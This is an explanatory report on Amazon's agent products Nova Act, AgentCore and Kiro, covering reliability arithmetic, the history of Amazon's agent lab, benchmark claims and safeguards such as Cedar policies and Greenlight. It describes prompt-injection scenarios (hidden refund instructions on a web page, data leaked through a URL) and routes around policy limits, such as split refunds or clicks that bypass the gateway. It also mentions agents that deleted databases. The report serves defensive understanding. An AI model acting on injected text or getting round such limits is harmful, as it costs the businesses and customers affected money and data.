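# Amazon's agentic AI products: Nova Act, Bedrock AgentCore and Kiro

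## What the three products are and why reliability is the issue

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells Nova Act, Bedrock AgentCore and Kiro to organisations that build or use AI agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, seeing the result of each. For example, a program that finds an order, checks its date and refunds the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to claim the refund is not. *Introducing Amazon Nova Act* (2025) made a similar distinction, saying that "agent" had mostly meant systems that answer in text and that Amazon wanted it to mean systems that complete tasks on a user's behalf.

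Nova Act is a model and toolkit for operating a web browser. It works on pages designed for people, which is useful because a lot of business software has no API that would let another program give it commands directly. AgentCore is a set of cloud services for running agents that use any company's model, and for restricting what those agents may do. Kiro is a programming environment in which agents write code from a written specification.

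Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. Its developers could write the agent's code in Kiro, run the agent on AgentCore, and use Nova Act for a step such as looking up a parcel on a courier's website that has no API. Amazon has partly integrated the products. Developers can write Nova Act scripts inside Kiro, and the *AWS News Blog* describes how AWS tools package a finished Nova Act workflow and deploy it to AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts it. A customer can also buy any one of the three without the others.

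The agent would issue the refund through a tool call, a structured request to an outside function or service, with a name and values, such as "refund, order 12, $40". The courier's page could expose the agent to prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction. For example, the page might contain a hidden request to refund another order as well. One common precaution is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach.

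Automated reasoning, another precaution, has become central to Amazon's sales pitch. It uses mathematical logic to prove that a statement holds in every case covered by a formal description of the system. A tester might try refunds of $40 and $4,000, but a proof can establish that no refund above $100 will ever go through, for any order or customer. AWS has used the method for more than a decade, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). One use is checking whether any combination of settings leaves a customer's stored files open to the internet.

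A proof that a policy holds covers all scenarios at once. Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the method as showing that a policy holds in one scenario and then trusting it in all of them. A proof also covers only the statement that somebody wrote down, so the proof about the $100 limit doesn't show whether a $40 refund went to the right person.

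### How small errors add up

Amazon has been fairly frank that agents are unreliable. Its *Building AI agents that actually work* (2025), which announced the full commercial version of Nova Act, says that "most agents only work sometimes", but also reports that Nova Act's customers were reaching 90% reliability on browser workflows. Earlier that year, Amazon had said the best models scored 30% to 60% on benchmarks of whole browser tasks. Those scores are old for this field, but the reason whole tasks fail so much more often than single steps has not changed.

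If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a five-step task 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes a twenty-step task 82% of the time. Assuming a browser task takes ten steps, success rates of 30% to 60% for the whole task correspond to 89% to 95% per step, so an agent that often fails the task would still look respectable in a demonstration of any single step.

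Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made the same point on a larger scale at the company's re:Invent conference in December 2026. Mzekandaba reports him saying that a 0.1% error rate across 1,000 loops gives a success rate of about 35% (the exact figure is 0.999^1000, or 36.8%). A loop is one round in which the agent acts and looks at the result. Garman also said that agents can follow the intended path 99% of the time. At 99% per loop, a run of 1,000 loops would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish 1,000 loops with 99% confidence, an agent could make only about one error in every 100,000 loops.

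These numbers are illustrative, and Garman did not present the 0.1% as a measurement of any Amazon product. They depend on two assumptions that often don't hold for real agents.

One assumption behind the formula is that errors are independent. An agent might work perfectly on nine days out of ten and fail at everything on the tenth because a website it depends on is down. Its average success rate per step would be 90%, yet it would also complete 90% of five-step tasks, well above the 59% that the formula gives. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. An agent that misreads an order number at step two may carry out steps three to ten correctly on the wrong order, or become more likely to make a mistake at each of them. A per-step rate measured on isolated steps would then overstate the agent's reliability on whole tasks.

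The other assumption is that nothing recovers from an error, so that a single slip ruins the task. Many slips do not. An agent that clicks the wrong menu can often see that the wrong page has opened and go back. Suppose that a check after each step catches a fraction *c* of the failures and that the agent then tries the step once more, with the same chance of success as before. Suppose too that the check never rejects a step that went well. The success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)*p*, and the gain over a long task can be very large:

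| Success per step | Steps | No checks | Check catches half of failures, one retry | Check catches all failures, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 75% | 95% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 36.8% | 61% | 99.9% |

By this arithmetic, the quality of the check matters about as much as the quality of the agent. In Garman's example, a perfect check and a single retry turn a likely failure into a near-certain success without improving the model. This partly explains the design of Nova Act, whose toolkit has developers split a workflow into small commands and lets them put ordinary Python tests between the commands.

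If the agent failed because it can't handle a page, it will probably fail again on a retry, and the real gain will be smaller than the table suggests. Retrying also can't undo a payment or restore a deleted database. Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them, because a later check can only report the damage. Wheatley mentions agents that have leaked customer data and deleted databases, and Amazon has a disputed case of its own, an outage of its Cost Explorer service that involved Kiro.

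Most companies have an employee review each important decision before the agent may act on it. This is slow, and many users feel it defeats the purpose of automating the work. Garman said customers commonly name trust as what keeps them from putting agents into production. Amazon's newest answer is AWS Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a service that blocks tool calls that violate a company's policies. In the arithmetic above, a service like this removes errors that break a written rule, but agents that follow every rule will still get the job wrong as often as before.

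### The lab behind Nova Act and the release of the products

Nova Act came from a team that Amazon largely hired from outside. David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, had co-founded the San Francisco startup Adept in 2022 to build agents for office software. Adept raised $350 million in March 2023 at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Amazon's hiring of Luan, four other co-founders and some of their colleagues became public on 28 June 2024, the date of Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology rather than buying the company, and GeekWire reported that around 20 employees would stay to run the business. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly examined the arrangement, since such deals can absorb a startup without a formal merger review.

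The new arrivals joined Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, then under Rohit Prasad. AGI means a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in general. In December 2024 Amazon announced a separate research group within the organisation, the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, with the Adept team at its core. Luan was its head and led it with Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had come to Amazon earlier in 2024 in a similar deal with his robotics company, Covariant. The lab first aimed to make useful agents that act in the digital and physical worlds. The founders wanted to keep it small, with a lot of computing power per researcher.

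Its first release was Nova Act, which Amazon put out as a research preview on 31 March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon introduces Nova Act, an AI agent*, 2025). Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence", so he saw the browser tool as a step in a much larger research programme. Kiro went into public preview in July 2025, according to VentureBeat, and Amazon also announced AgentCore, a set of seven core services, that year.

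All three moved forward at re:Invent in December 2025. AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025) records that Nova Act reached general availability, Amazon's name for a full commercial release, on 2 December, at first in a single AWS region. AgentCore gained a feature named Policy, which blocks unauthorised actions from outside the agent's own code. Kiro gained an autonomous agent, one of a group that Amazon said could "work for hours or days without constant intervention". An agent that works for that long runs many loops, so Garman's example applies directly to Kiro. Greenlight followed in preview on 1 December 2026.

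The lab no longer existed by then. The leadership changes began two weeks after Nova Act's commercial launch with a memo from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, which Amazon published and Fortune (2025) covered on 17 December. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, who had been at the company for 27 years, in charge of the AGI organisation, chip development and quantum computing. Abbeel took charge of frontier model research, the team that builds the base model. Prasad would leave at the end of the year.

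Luan left in February 2026, saying that with AGI so close he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". GeekWire found that four of the five Adept co-founders had now left. Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept hire, was still leading research on training the agent models.

On 22 July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs across the AGI organisation, Reuters reported (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*). Later that week a spokesperson told GeekWire that the company was closing the San Francisco site, which had about 80 people at its peak, and that frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Nova Act stayed on sale.

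Commentators disagree about how much the closure reveals. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* treated it as the clearest sign yet that Amazon had retreated from a race it never really led. DeSantis took over in December, two months before Luan left, but part of the article's case rests on the leaders leaving before Amazon folded their work under DeSantis. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) read the same layoffs as a sign that Amazon was becoming choosier, and pointed to about $200 billion in capital spending planned for the year. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because data centres can serve other companies' models as easily as Amazon's own.

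What Amazon has said and done about its models is better evidence. DeSantis conceded in June 2026 that the models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, but said the company still meant to build one of the most capable. In December it released Ergo, a new open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download (Hof, 2026, *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*). So the claim that Amazon has given up building its own models looks wrong. But Abbeel's role is less reassuring than the July statement implied, because he had already held it for seven months and it concerns base models, whereas the San Francisco lab existed to work on agents.

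The closure probably matters most to Nova Act customers. AgentCore runs agents built on anyone's model, so it depends little on Amazon's own research, but Nova Act depends on it heavily. The lab attributed Nova Act's reliability to training the model, the toolkit and the browser controls together as one system, and much of the group that did that work has since left or lost its site.

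## Nova Act: how it operates a browser and how reliable it is

Nova Act consists of a model that runs on Amazon's servers and a Python toolkit (the SDK) that controls the browser. A developer writes a Python script that opens a web page and then instructs the model through act() calls. Each call gives one instruction in plain language, such as "search for hotels in Houston", and covers a small part of a browser task.

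AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a service card that sets out the product's design and limits, describes what happens during a call:

1. The toolkit takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to the model with the instruction.
2. The model reasons about what it sees and chooses an action, such as a click, a keystroke or a scroll.
3. Amazon's filters check the action and pass it back to the toolkit.
4. The toolkit performs the action through Playwright, a program for controlling browsers from code.
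5. The toolkit takes a new screenshot, and the process repeats until the model decides that the task is complete.

Amazon calls each round a step. Because the model works from the picture on the screen, the developer doesn't have to write code for each website's layout. Conventional scripts often find a button by its name in the page's code, so they break when the site's owner changes that name.

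The weak point is that a call ends as a success when the model marks the task as finished, even if, for example, it never submitted the form. Other failures are easier to notice because the toolkit raises an error that the Python script can catch. This happens if the model marks the task as impossible, produces output that the toolkit can't interpret, or reaches its step limit (30 by default).

### Splitting a task into small calls

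Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide in the product's public code repository, advises that Nova Act works most reliably on tasks of fewer than 30 steps. Errors have more chances to build up in longer tasks. For example, the guide advises against using a single instruction to book a hotel, a rental car and lunch. It recommends three calls instead, with Python passing the hotel's address from the first to the other two. If this is still unreliable, the developer can split the job into six calls.

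Ordinary Python between the calls can handle sorting, arithmetic and looping, which code does more reliably than a model. It can also test each result before the script continues. To make results testable, the developer can attach a schema, which describes the form an answer must take. For example, a schema for a distance might require a number and a unit. The toolkit would then flag an answer such as "not far", but it would accept a wrong number in the right form.

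Amazon illustrated its March 2025 announcement with a search for flats by cycling distance to a train station, and the repository includes a similar sample. A script for this could use one act() call to search a property website with the right filters and a second to return the address and rent of each flat on the page. Python would discard duplicates. The script would then open several browser sessions at once, because each session can control only one browser. In each session, Nova Act would look up the cycling route from one flat to the station on a maps website and return the distance. Finally, Python would sort the flats.

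| Fault | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't get past a cookie notice | The call runs out of steps and raises an error |
| The agent ignores the rent limit | Python compares each rent with the limit |
| The agent returns "12 minutes" as the distance | The schema, if it allows only units of length |
| One of the map searches crashes | An error for that flat alone, which the script can retry |
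| The agent picks the wrong station | Nothing, unless the developer adds a check for it |

The wrong station is the most troublesome of these faults, because the script would finish normally but rank the flats in the wrong order. Asking the agent for the station's name as well would help, but the same model would read the same screen and might repeat its mistake. Python could make a more independent check by reading the name from the page's code through Playwright, but the developer would then be back to writing code for one website's layout.

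Running the map searches in parallel saves time, since pages are slow to load. Giving each flat its own call also means that a failure affects only that flat. Suppose there are 20 flats, six steps per flat and a 99% success rate per step. A single long call would get all 120 steps right only 30% of the time. With separate calls, about 19 of the 20 distances would be right on average.

When testing its website and apps, Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, uses the model for the first run of each test. Later runs replay the recorded actions without the model, which is needed again only when the page changes. Amazon reports that the replays are three times faster and have no AI costs.

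### Training and human supervision

When Amazon launched Nova Act in March 2025, it argued that agents would need reinforcement learning, as well as training to copy simple demonstrations, to become reliable on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens the choices that led to success.

For the full release that December, Amazon trained a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, one of its cheaper models, in this way. The model practised on simulated customer databases, travel sites and project management tools, which Amazon calls "gyms". According to AWS's service card, Amazon also fine-tuned the model on examples annotated by people, and used reinforcement learning partly to teach it to recover when a page behaved unexpectedly. Simulated sites suit this kind of training because developers can reset them after every attempt and a wrong booking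 has no real consequences.

Amazon compares the method to a chess program that improves by playing against itself. The comparison is a bit generous, because simulated chess has the same rules as real chess, whereas a simulated travel site lacks many of the problems that trip agents up on real ones, such as slow pages and sudden redesigns. There is some evidence that the training carries over to real sites. Amazon says 1Password, which makes a password manager, got a single instruction to work across hundreds of websites. But the instruction covered only signing in, and Amazon gave no success rate.

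When the agent gets stuck, it can send a screenshot to a reviewer, who approves or rejects the next move, or give an employee live control of the browser, for example to solve a CAPTCHA or enter a login code. Both options work only if the developer includes the necessary functions in the script, although Amazon advertises that Nova Act escalates to a human "when appropriate". AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) recommends a ready-made package that customers install in their own AWS account and that alerts supervisors by Slack or email.

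An agent can also request help only with problems it detects. Having the Python script pause for approval before every payment is safer than letting the model decide whether to request it.

### The two claims of 90% reliability

Amazon has made two claims of about 90% reliability for Nova Act, and they are easy to confuse.

Amazon's March 2025 claim was about individual page elements. Amazon wrote in its launch post that it had "focused on scoring >90% on internal evals" of features that cause trouble for other models, such as date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups. The post doesn't list the tasks or give their number, and "focused on" leaves it slightly unclear whether 90% was a result or a target.

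The December 2025 claim was about whole workflows. In its release post, Amazon reported that customers were achieving 90% reliability on jobs such as updating a customer's record. A press release from Amazon (2025) attributed the 90% to workflows "built by early customers". AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* cites "over 90% task reliability at scale", and another page from Amazon cites more than 90% on "end-to-end complex tasks". These last two descriptions present a result for some early customers as a general property of the product. Neither the release post nor the AWS post gives the number of workflows or runs, or makes clear whether Amazon or its customers counted the successes.

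The December claim is much stronger, because errors add up over a workflow. A workflow of ten interactions needs about 99% reliability on each one to reach 90% overall.

The rate may be lower on a new workflow, because early customers probably chose tasks that suited Nova Act and adjusted their instructions until they worked. Customers whose workflows kept failing would have had little reason to deploy them, so the figure may exclude the worst cases.

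The 90% figure also doesn't show what happens in the other 10% of runs. An error message that sends the job to an employee is a nuisance, but a wrong entry in a customer's record could go unnoticed for months. VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* quotes a warning that people would probably stop using an agent that deleted their database one time in ten. Sola Systems, a startup that uses Nova Act to automate office work for its clients, told Amazon that it handles processes "where errors aren't acceptable" and that these run hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 90% reliability, 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 failures, so Sola must be doing much better than 90% or catching the failures in some other way.

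AWS gives no completion rate in the service card. It recommends that customers measure reliability on their own workflows, and it counts a run as successful only if the agent does what the instruction specified, makes no errors that need manual intervention, and meets safety and other standards. Customers will learn more from these tests than from the 90% figure.

### Benchmark scores

The March 2025 launch post also included scores on two public benchmarks, ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web, which test whether a model can find the right element on a screen. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's technical report on an earlier set of models, describes a test of this kind. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and only has to locate the relevant button, link or field, not complete a task. Its answer is correct if the location falls within that element's borders.

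| Benchmark | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's agent (CUA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.806 |
| GroundUI Web | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

By Amazon's own figures, Nova Act beat both competitors on both parts of ScreenSpot but came last on GroundUI Web. Amazon nevertheless claimed "best-in-class performance" on both benchmarks in the same post, and Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* later made much the same claim. VentureBeat reported the GroundUI Web result correctly.

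The gap on GroundUI Web is only about two percentage points, though, and chance could easily explain that with the 1,000 samples used in Amazon's technical report. Nova Act's lead over Claude on icons is only slightly larger, at 2.5 points. Amazon also ran the competitors' models itself with simple prompts, and acknowledged that better prompts might exist.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest because they compare a trial version of Nova Act with two competitors from early 2025. For the December 2025 release, Amazon claimed that Nova Act beat other models on WorkArena L1 and REAL Bench. Those benchmarks are more relevant because the agent has to complete tasks, not just locate a button.

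Independent results for Nova Act are hard to find. *CAP* (2026) used 198 tasks that span several websites to test five commercial browser agents, including Manus and Comet, and the open-source agent Browser-Use with three different models. It would have been a good test of Nova Act, because the search for flats is this kind of task, but the benchmark left it out. The public evidence for Nova Act's reliability therefore comes almost entirely from Amazon and from customers Amazon chose to quote.

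### Documented risks and safeguards

In the repository, Amazon warns of prompt injection, in which commands in social media posts, forum comments or attachments could make Nova Act ignore its instructions, take unauthorised actions or leak data. Amazon has trained the model to resist these attacks but doesn't guarantee that it will always do so, and advises users to monitor the agent and review its actions. This advice is hard to reconcile with the launch post, where Amazon promised that once a workflow works, "there's no need to watch it perform each action".

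The main safeguard is a list of permitted websites. The developer writes a short Python function, which Amazon calls a state guardrail, that checks the page's address after each observation and can halt the call. AWS suggests, as an alternative, telling the agent in plain language to stay on one website. This is much weaker because a prompt injection on a page can make the model disregard that instruction but can't change the function's rule.

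A list of permitted websites won't stop every attack. In the search for flats, a landlord could put malicious text in a listing on the permitted property site. The function also runs only after the agent has reached a page. It can keep the agent from acting on a forbidden site, but if an attacker has tricked the agent into putting private data in the web address, the site may already have received the data.

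Some of the toolkit's default settings limit the harm an attack can do. Nova Act can't open or upload local files unless the developer names the permitted locations. AWS also recommends giving the agent only the tools it needs for the workflow.

Amazon recommends keeping passwords away from the model. The agent clicks on the password field, and Python then types the password through Playwright. This doesn't protect sensitive information that is visible on the page, such as a credit card number, which will appear in the next screenshot. Contrary to Amazon's advice, an example in AWS's user guide puts an access token, which works much like a password, in the text of an act() call.

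In the service card, AWS also reports that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of prompts for unsafe activities such as fraud or making weapons, and 99.5% of prompts involving stereotypes or bias. AWS describes both test sets as proprietary. Neither figure measures resistance to prompt injection, which is a more likely problem than harmful user requests for a company that trusts its staff.

### What Amazon offers and supports in late 2026

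Developers can try Nova Act for free, within daily limits, on Amazon's website or with a personal key. Amazon collects screenshots from this free version to improve its services. Under the terms for companies that use the paid AWS service, AWS doesn't train Nova Act on their data. These companies can run their workflows on AgentCore, which also offers a cloud-hosted browser. The user guide lists only one AWS region, in Northern Virginia, and the service card describes the product as optimised for English. Nova Act's ability to call tools outside the browser is still in preview.

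The closure of the lab that built Nova Act and Amazon's cuts to its other models have made Nova Act's future less certain. In July 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was winding down Nova models including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas to concentrate on one new frontier model. Nova Act was not among the models named there or in eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), although it belongs to the same family. The main announcements that Hof picked out from re:Invent in December 2026 were Ergo, Greenlight and new Trainium chips, and did not include a browser agent.

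AWS promises to support each full release of the Nova Act model for at least a year. Version 1.0 came out on 2 December 2025, so its guaranteed support ended on 2 December 2026, though Amazon may still offer it. The user guide lists version 1.1 as a preview and doesn't list a later full release, but its revision history stops in April 2026, so a newer version may have appeared since. Customers who rely on version 1.0 may want to ask AWS how long it will remain available.

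## Bedrock AgentCore: how agents are run and restricted

Nova Act's main safeguards are Python functions in the developer's script. AgentCore puts more of its controls outside the agent, where the model can't change them.

### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent for a $40 refund on order 12. AgentCore Runtime starts a session for the conversation in a separate computing environment, which should keep one customer's data out of another's session. A session can last up to eight hours, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs*. A refund takes only a few minutes, but reconciling a month of payments might take much longer.

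The agent needs access to the shop's order system and payment service. AgentCore Identity gives the agent its own identity and keeps the necessary passwords and access tokens in a vault. In the documentation for a sample project, AWS explains that tokens go from the vault to the tools without passing through the model. A prompt injection therefore can't make the model reveal a token, but it could still make the model misuse the tool that the token unlocks.

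AgentCore Memory stores the earlier messages in the conversation as context for the agent. It can also keep facts between sessions, such as the customer's preference for store credit. This saves the customer from repeating themselves, but wrong facts can persist too.

The model then produces a tool call for the refund, "refund, order 12, $40". The call goes to AgentCore Gateway, a single address through which the agent reaches its tools. The gateway can present a company's existing software as tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other programs. The gateway checks the call against the company's policy and, if the policy allows it, passes the call to the payment tool, which makes the refund and returns the result.

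AgentCore Observability records an agent's steps, including the tools used, the time taken and any errors. In April 2026 AWS shortened the wait for a complete record to under ten seconds, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Staff can therefore notice a problem early, but not in time to stop the payment that caused it.

AgentCore also has two ready-made tools. Browser is a cloud-hosted web browser, which the agent could use to look up a parcel on the courier's website. Staff can watch a session live or replay it afterwards. Code Interpreter provides a sandbox for running code that the agent writes, for example to work out a partial refund on a discounted order.

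Researchers found in March 2026 that an AgentCore sandbox was not completely isolated, although AWS had advertised it as such. AWS first changed its documentation to warn customers of the risk, and had reportedly fixed the problem by April.

### Policy: a refund limit outside the agent

Policy, the service that supplies the gateway's rules, became generally available in March 2026 in thirteen AWS regions. A developer can write a rule in plain language, such as "the agent may refund up to $100", and Policy turns it into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Slightly simplified, the result might look like this:

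```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and this rule doesn't restrict who that can be. The next two lines limit the rule to the refund tool on the shop's gateway. The last line sets the condition, with the amount in whole dollars.

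The call "refund, order 12, $40" meets the condition, so the gateway passes it on. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the payment tool never receives the call "refund, order 12, $400", which doesn't meet the condition. Developers can also write "forbid" rules, which override every "permit" rule. For example, the retailer could forbid refunds on gift cards whatever the amount.

The retailer could instead have put "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, but that would be as weak as the plain-language website restriction for Nova Act. Hidden text on the courier's page could still make the model request a $400 refund, but Policy would block it.

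Policy protects the retailer only if the agent's requests pass through an AgentCore gateway, where AWS says Policy checks all agent traffic. If a developer puts the payment service's password in the agent's own code, the agent can contact the service directly and the $100 limit won't apply. The limit also won't apply if the agent uses Nova Act to click the refund button on the shop's administration page, because Nova Act performs its clicks through Playwright rather than the gateway. The retailer would need to make the gateway the only route to a refund.

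A second weakness is that a Cedar rule applies to each request separately. An agent could refund $150 in two calls of $75, and the gateway would allow both. AWS has also released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequences of actions, and is building it into Policy. A Dogwood rule could cap an agent's total refunds per day. Such caps matter more as agents gain direct access to money. In May 2026, AWS began a preview of a payments service, built with Coinbase and Stripe, that lets agents pay for data and web content on their own.

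In June 2026 AWS added content filters. Such filters generally estimate whether text is harmful or contains private information, so they can misjudge individual messages. They are useful for problems that are hard to express as a condition on a number or a name, but they don't offer the same guarantee as the refund limit.

### Evaluations: scores from a sample of behaviour

AgentCore Evaluations also became generally available in March 2026. It has 13 built-in evaluators that score, for example, the quality and safety of an agent's answers, whether the agent completed the task and how it used its tools. A language model judges the agent on each measure and writes an explanation, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

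Developers can also compare an agent's behaviour with a reference answer or an expected series of tool calls. For a refund, they might expect the agent to look up the order, check the customer's identity and only then pay. In May 2026 AWS added tools that replay past sessions and simulate customers, so that developers can test a change before releasing it to customers.

A good score is evidence of how the agent usually behaves, whereas a rule at the gateway applies to every call that passes through. If an agent issues an improper refund once in every 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of containing none. Even finding none in 300 conversations would justify only 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The judge can also make mistakes, since it is a language model too.

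Customers can replace the judge with ordinary code. A short function could check without error whether each refund was at most $100, but it would check only the refunds in the sample, and only after the agent had made them.

Evaluations is more useful for questions that a Cedar rule can't settle. For example, an agent may give a $40 refund that satisfies every rule even though the customer's complaint was false, or refuse a fair request so rudely that the customer never comes back. It makes sense for a company to use Policy to block actions that must never happen and Evaluations to assess the quality of everything else.

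### AWS Greenlight: checking the rules before using them

Writing rules by hand becomes harder as their number grows. An agent might have 30 tools, and a rule that looks safe on its own may open a gap when combined with another. AWS Greenlight, which is still in preview, is meant to help write and check the rules.

Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to all tools and network destinations, as Pogorelec explains. The team chooses which connections to allow and selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from these materials. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for unintended paths to resources the agent isn't approved to access. Before accepting a proposed rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to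 Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents.

The check searches for a counterexample. To find out whether the agent could ever refund more than $100, a program called a solver looks for a refund call above $100 that the rules permit. If the Cedar rule above is the only one that covers refunds, the amount would have to be both at most $100 and more than $100. That is impossible, which proves that the limit holds for every order and customer.

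If a colleague then added a rule permitting refunds of up to $500 for members of the shop's loyalty scheme, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a $101 refund to a member. The team would have to decide whether they intended that exception.

An agent's permissions can also be dangerous in combination, even if each may be harmless alone. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email could send the records to a stranger. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes how Greenlight looks for combinations like this.

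Greenlight can also enforce rules that depend on what has already happened. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, calls this one of Greenlight's main advances. He notes that enforcement outside the agent is not new, since Policy and an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in April 2026 already provided it.

The retailer could therefore add a second rule that the agent may issue a refund only if an identity check earlier in the same task returned "verified". Proving that this rule holds doesn't require listing every possible series of calls. Each task begins with the customer marked as unverified. Only a "verified" result from the identity tool changes that mark, and the gateway refuses all refunds until then. No single call can bypass these restrictions, so no series of calls of any length can either.

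| What happens | $100 limit only | $100 limit and identity rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds $40 without a check | Allowed | Refused |
| The check returns "verified" and the agent refunds $40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The check returns "verified" and the agent refunds $400 | Refused | Refused |
| The check wrongly returns "verified" for an impostor and the agent refunds $40 | Allowed | Allowed |
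| The agent checks one customer and refunds $40 on another's order | Allowed | Allowed, unless the rule links the check to the order |

In the last two cases the agent gives money to the wrong person without breaking either rule.

### How far the mathematical certainty goes

Amazon markets this method with strong claims. Wheatley reports that AWS says automated reasoning can prove or disprove statements "with 100% certainty", and according to the summary of Mzekandaba's article, Greenlight gives agents "mathematical certainty". Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, a post on AWS's site for startups, promise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA".

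These claims are fair if they refer to the formal rules, which a correct proof covers in full. AWS has also gone further than most companies in checking the policy language itself. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, it proves that the policy language is correct using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This should rule out some errors in how the gateway interprets a rule.

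The claims are misleading if customers take them to mean that the agent will do the right thing. IEEE Spectrum reported a similar objection from the computer scientist André Platzer, that the formal rule may not match what people meant. For example, the Cedar rule limits the amount to 100 but doesn't mention a currency. If the shop began selling in Kuwait, the agent could refund 100 dinars, worth more than $300, and the proof would still be correct.

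AWS is more careful in its technical documentation than in its marketing. Dickson praises its page on Greenlight's limitations for setting out the assumptions behind each type of result, down to how the service rounds numbers. According to CBINEWS's report of his account, the analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately. The proof therefore does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". This is a serious gap for the refund example, because the second rule depends entirely on that reply.

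Greenlight also can identify managers only if a rule or a tool call includes that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on refunds to "UK" accounts might miss those marked "United Kingdom". Some checks end without a clear result.

The permissions check covers only the runtime and gateway that the customer names, so it doesn't rule out the agent having access to another gateway. A company with several teams building agents could easily have a forgotten gateway with looser rules, and a proof about the new gateway would not reveal it.

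Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules, which adds some risk. The model may misread a procedure or treat a bad habit in the logs as normal practice. Automated reasoning will catch a draft that contradicts another rule, but not a mistaken one that is consistent with the rest, so someone who understands the business has to read the drafts.

This may be the hardest part for many customers. Dickson points out that most companies keep their policies in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Garman told the consultancies and other partners that install AWS products that customers "need your help" to implement such tools. LoanLogics, an early user that sells technology for auditing mortgages, has the opposite problem. Pogorelec says it wants its agents to follow the thousands of written policies that lenders receive from government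 agencies, investors and banks.

Some instructions don't suit formal rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Info-Tech, told CBINEWS that a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. He also said that people who approve every action start to miss things over time. The same could happen with Greenlight, because it keeps proposing new rules after deployment based on the agent's recent activity. An employee who approves dozens of these in a row could gradually loosen the restrictions without meaning to.

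A refused call also leaves the work unfinished. If the gateway blocks an agent's attempt to refund $400, someone still has to deal with the customer.

People outside the early users have had little chance to test how well Greenlight works. It doesn't yet support groups of agents that hand work to one another, although AWS plans to add this. Most of the customers AWS has named, including Delta Air Lines, are still planning or starting to use it. AWS hasn't published terms for exporting rules to another company's system, so a customer that writes hundreds of rules may find it difficult to leave.

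Dickson advises companies to run new rules at first in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and to give each rule a named owner. He suggests treating every result that reads "verified, provided that..." as a list of assumptions to check. Until the rules have proved reliable, he would keep a person involved in any action that the company can't undo. At the retailer, an employee would therefore keep approving refunds, including those below $100, for at least the first few weeks.

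## Kiro: writing software from a specification, and what went wrong

AgentCore restricts an agent while it runs, but many software faults start earlier, when somebody writes the code. Kiro, Amazon's tool for that stage, comes as a desktop editor, a command-line program and a web version. In all three, agents write most of the code.

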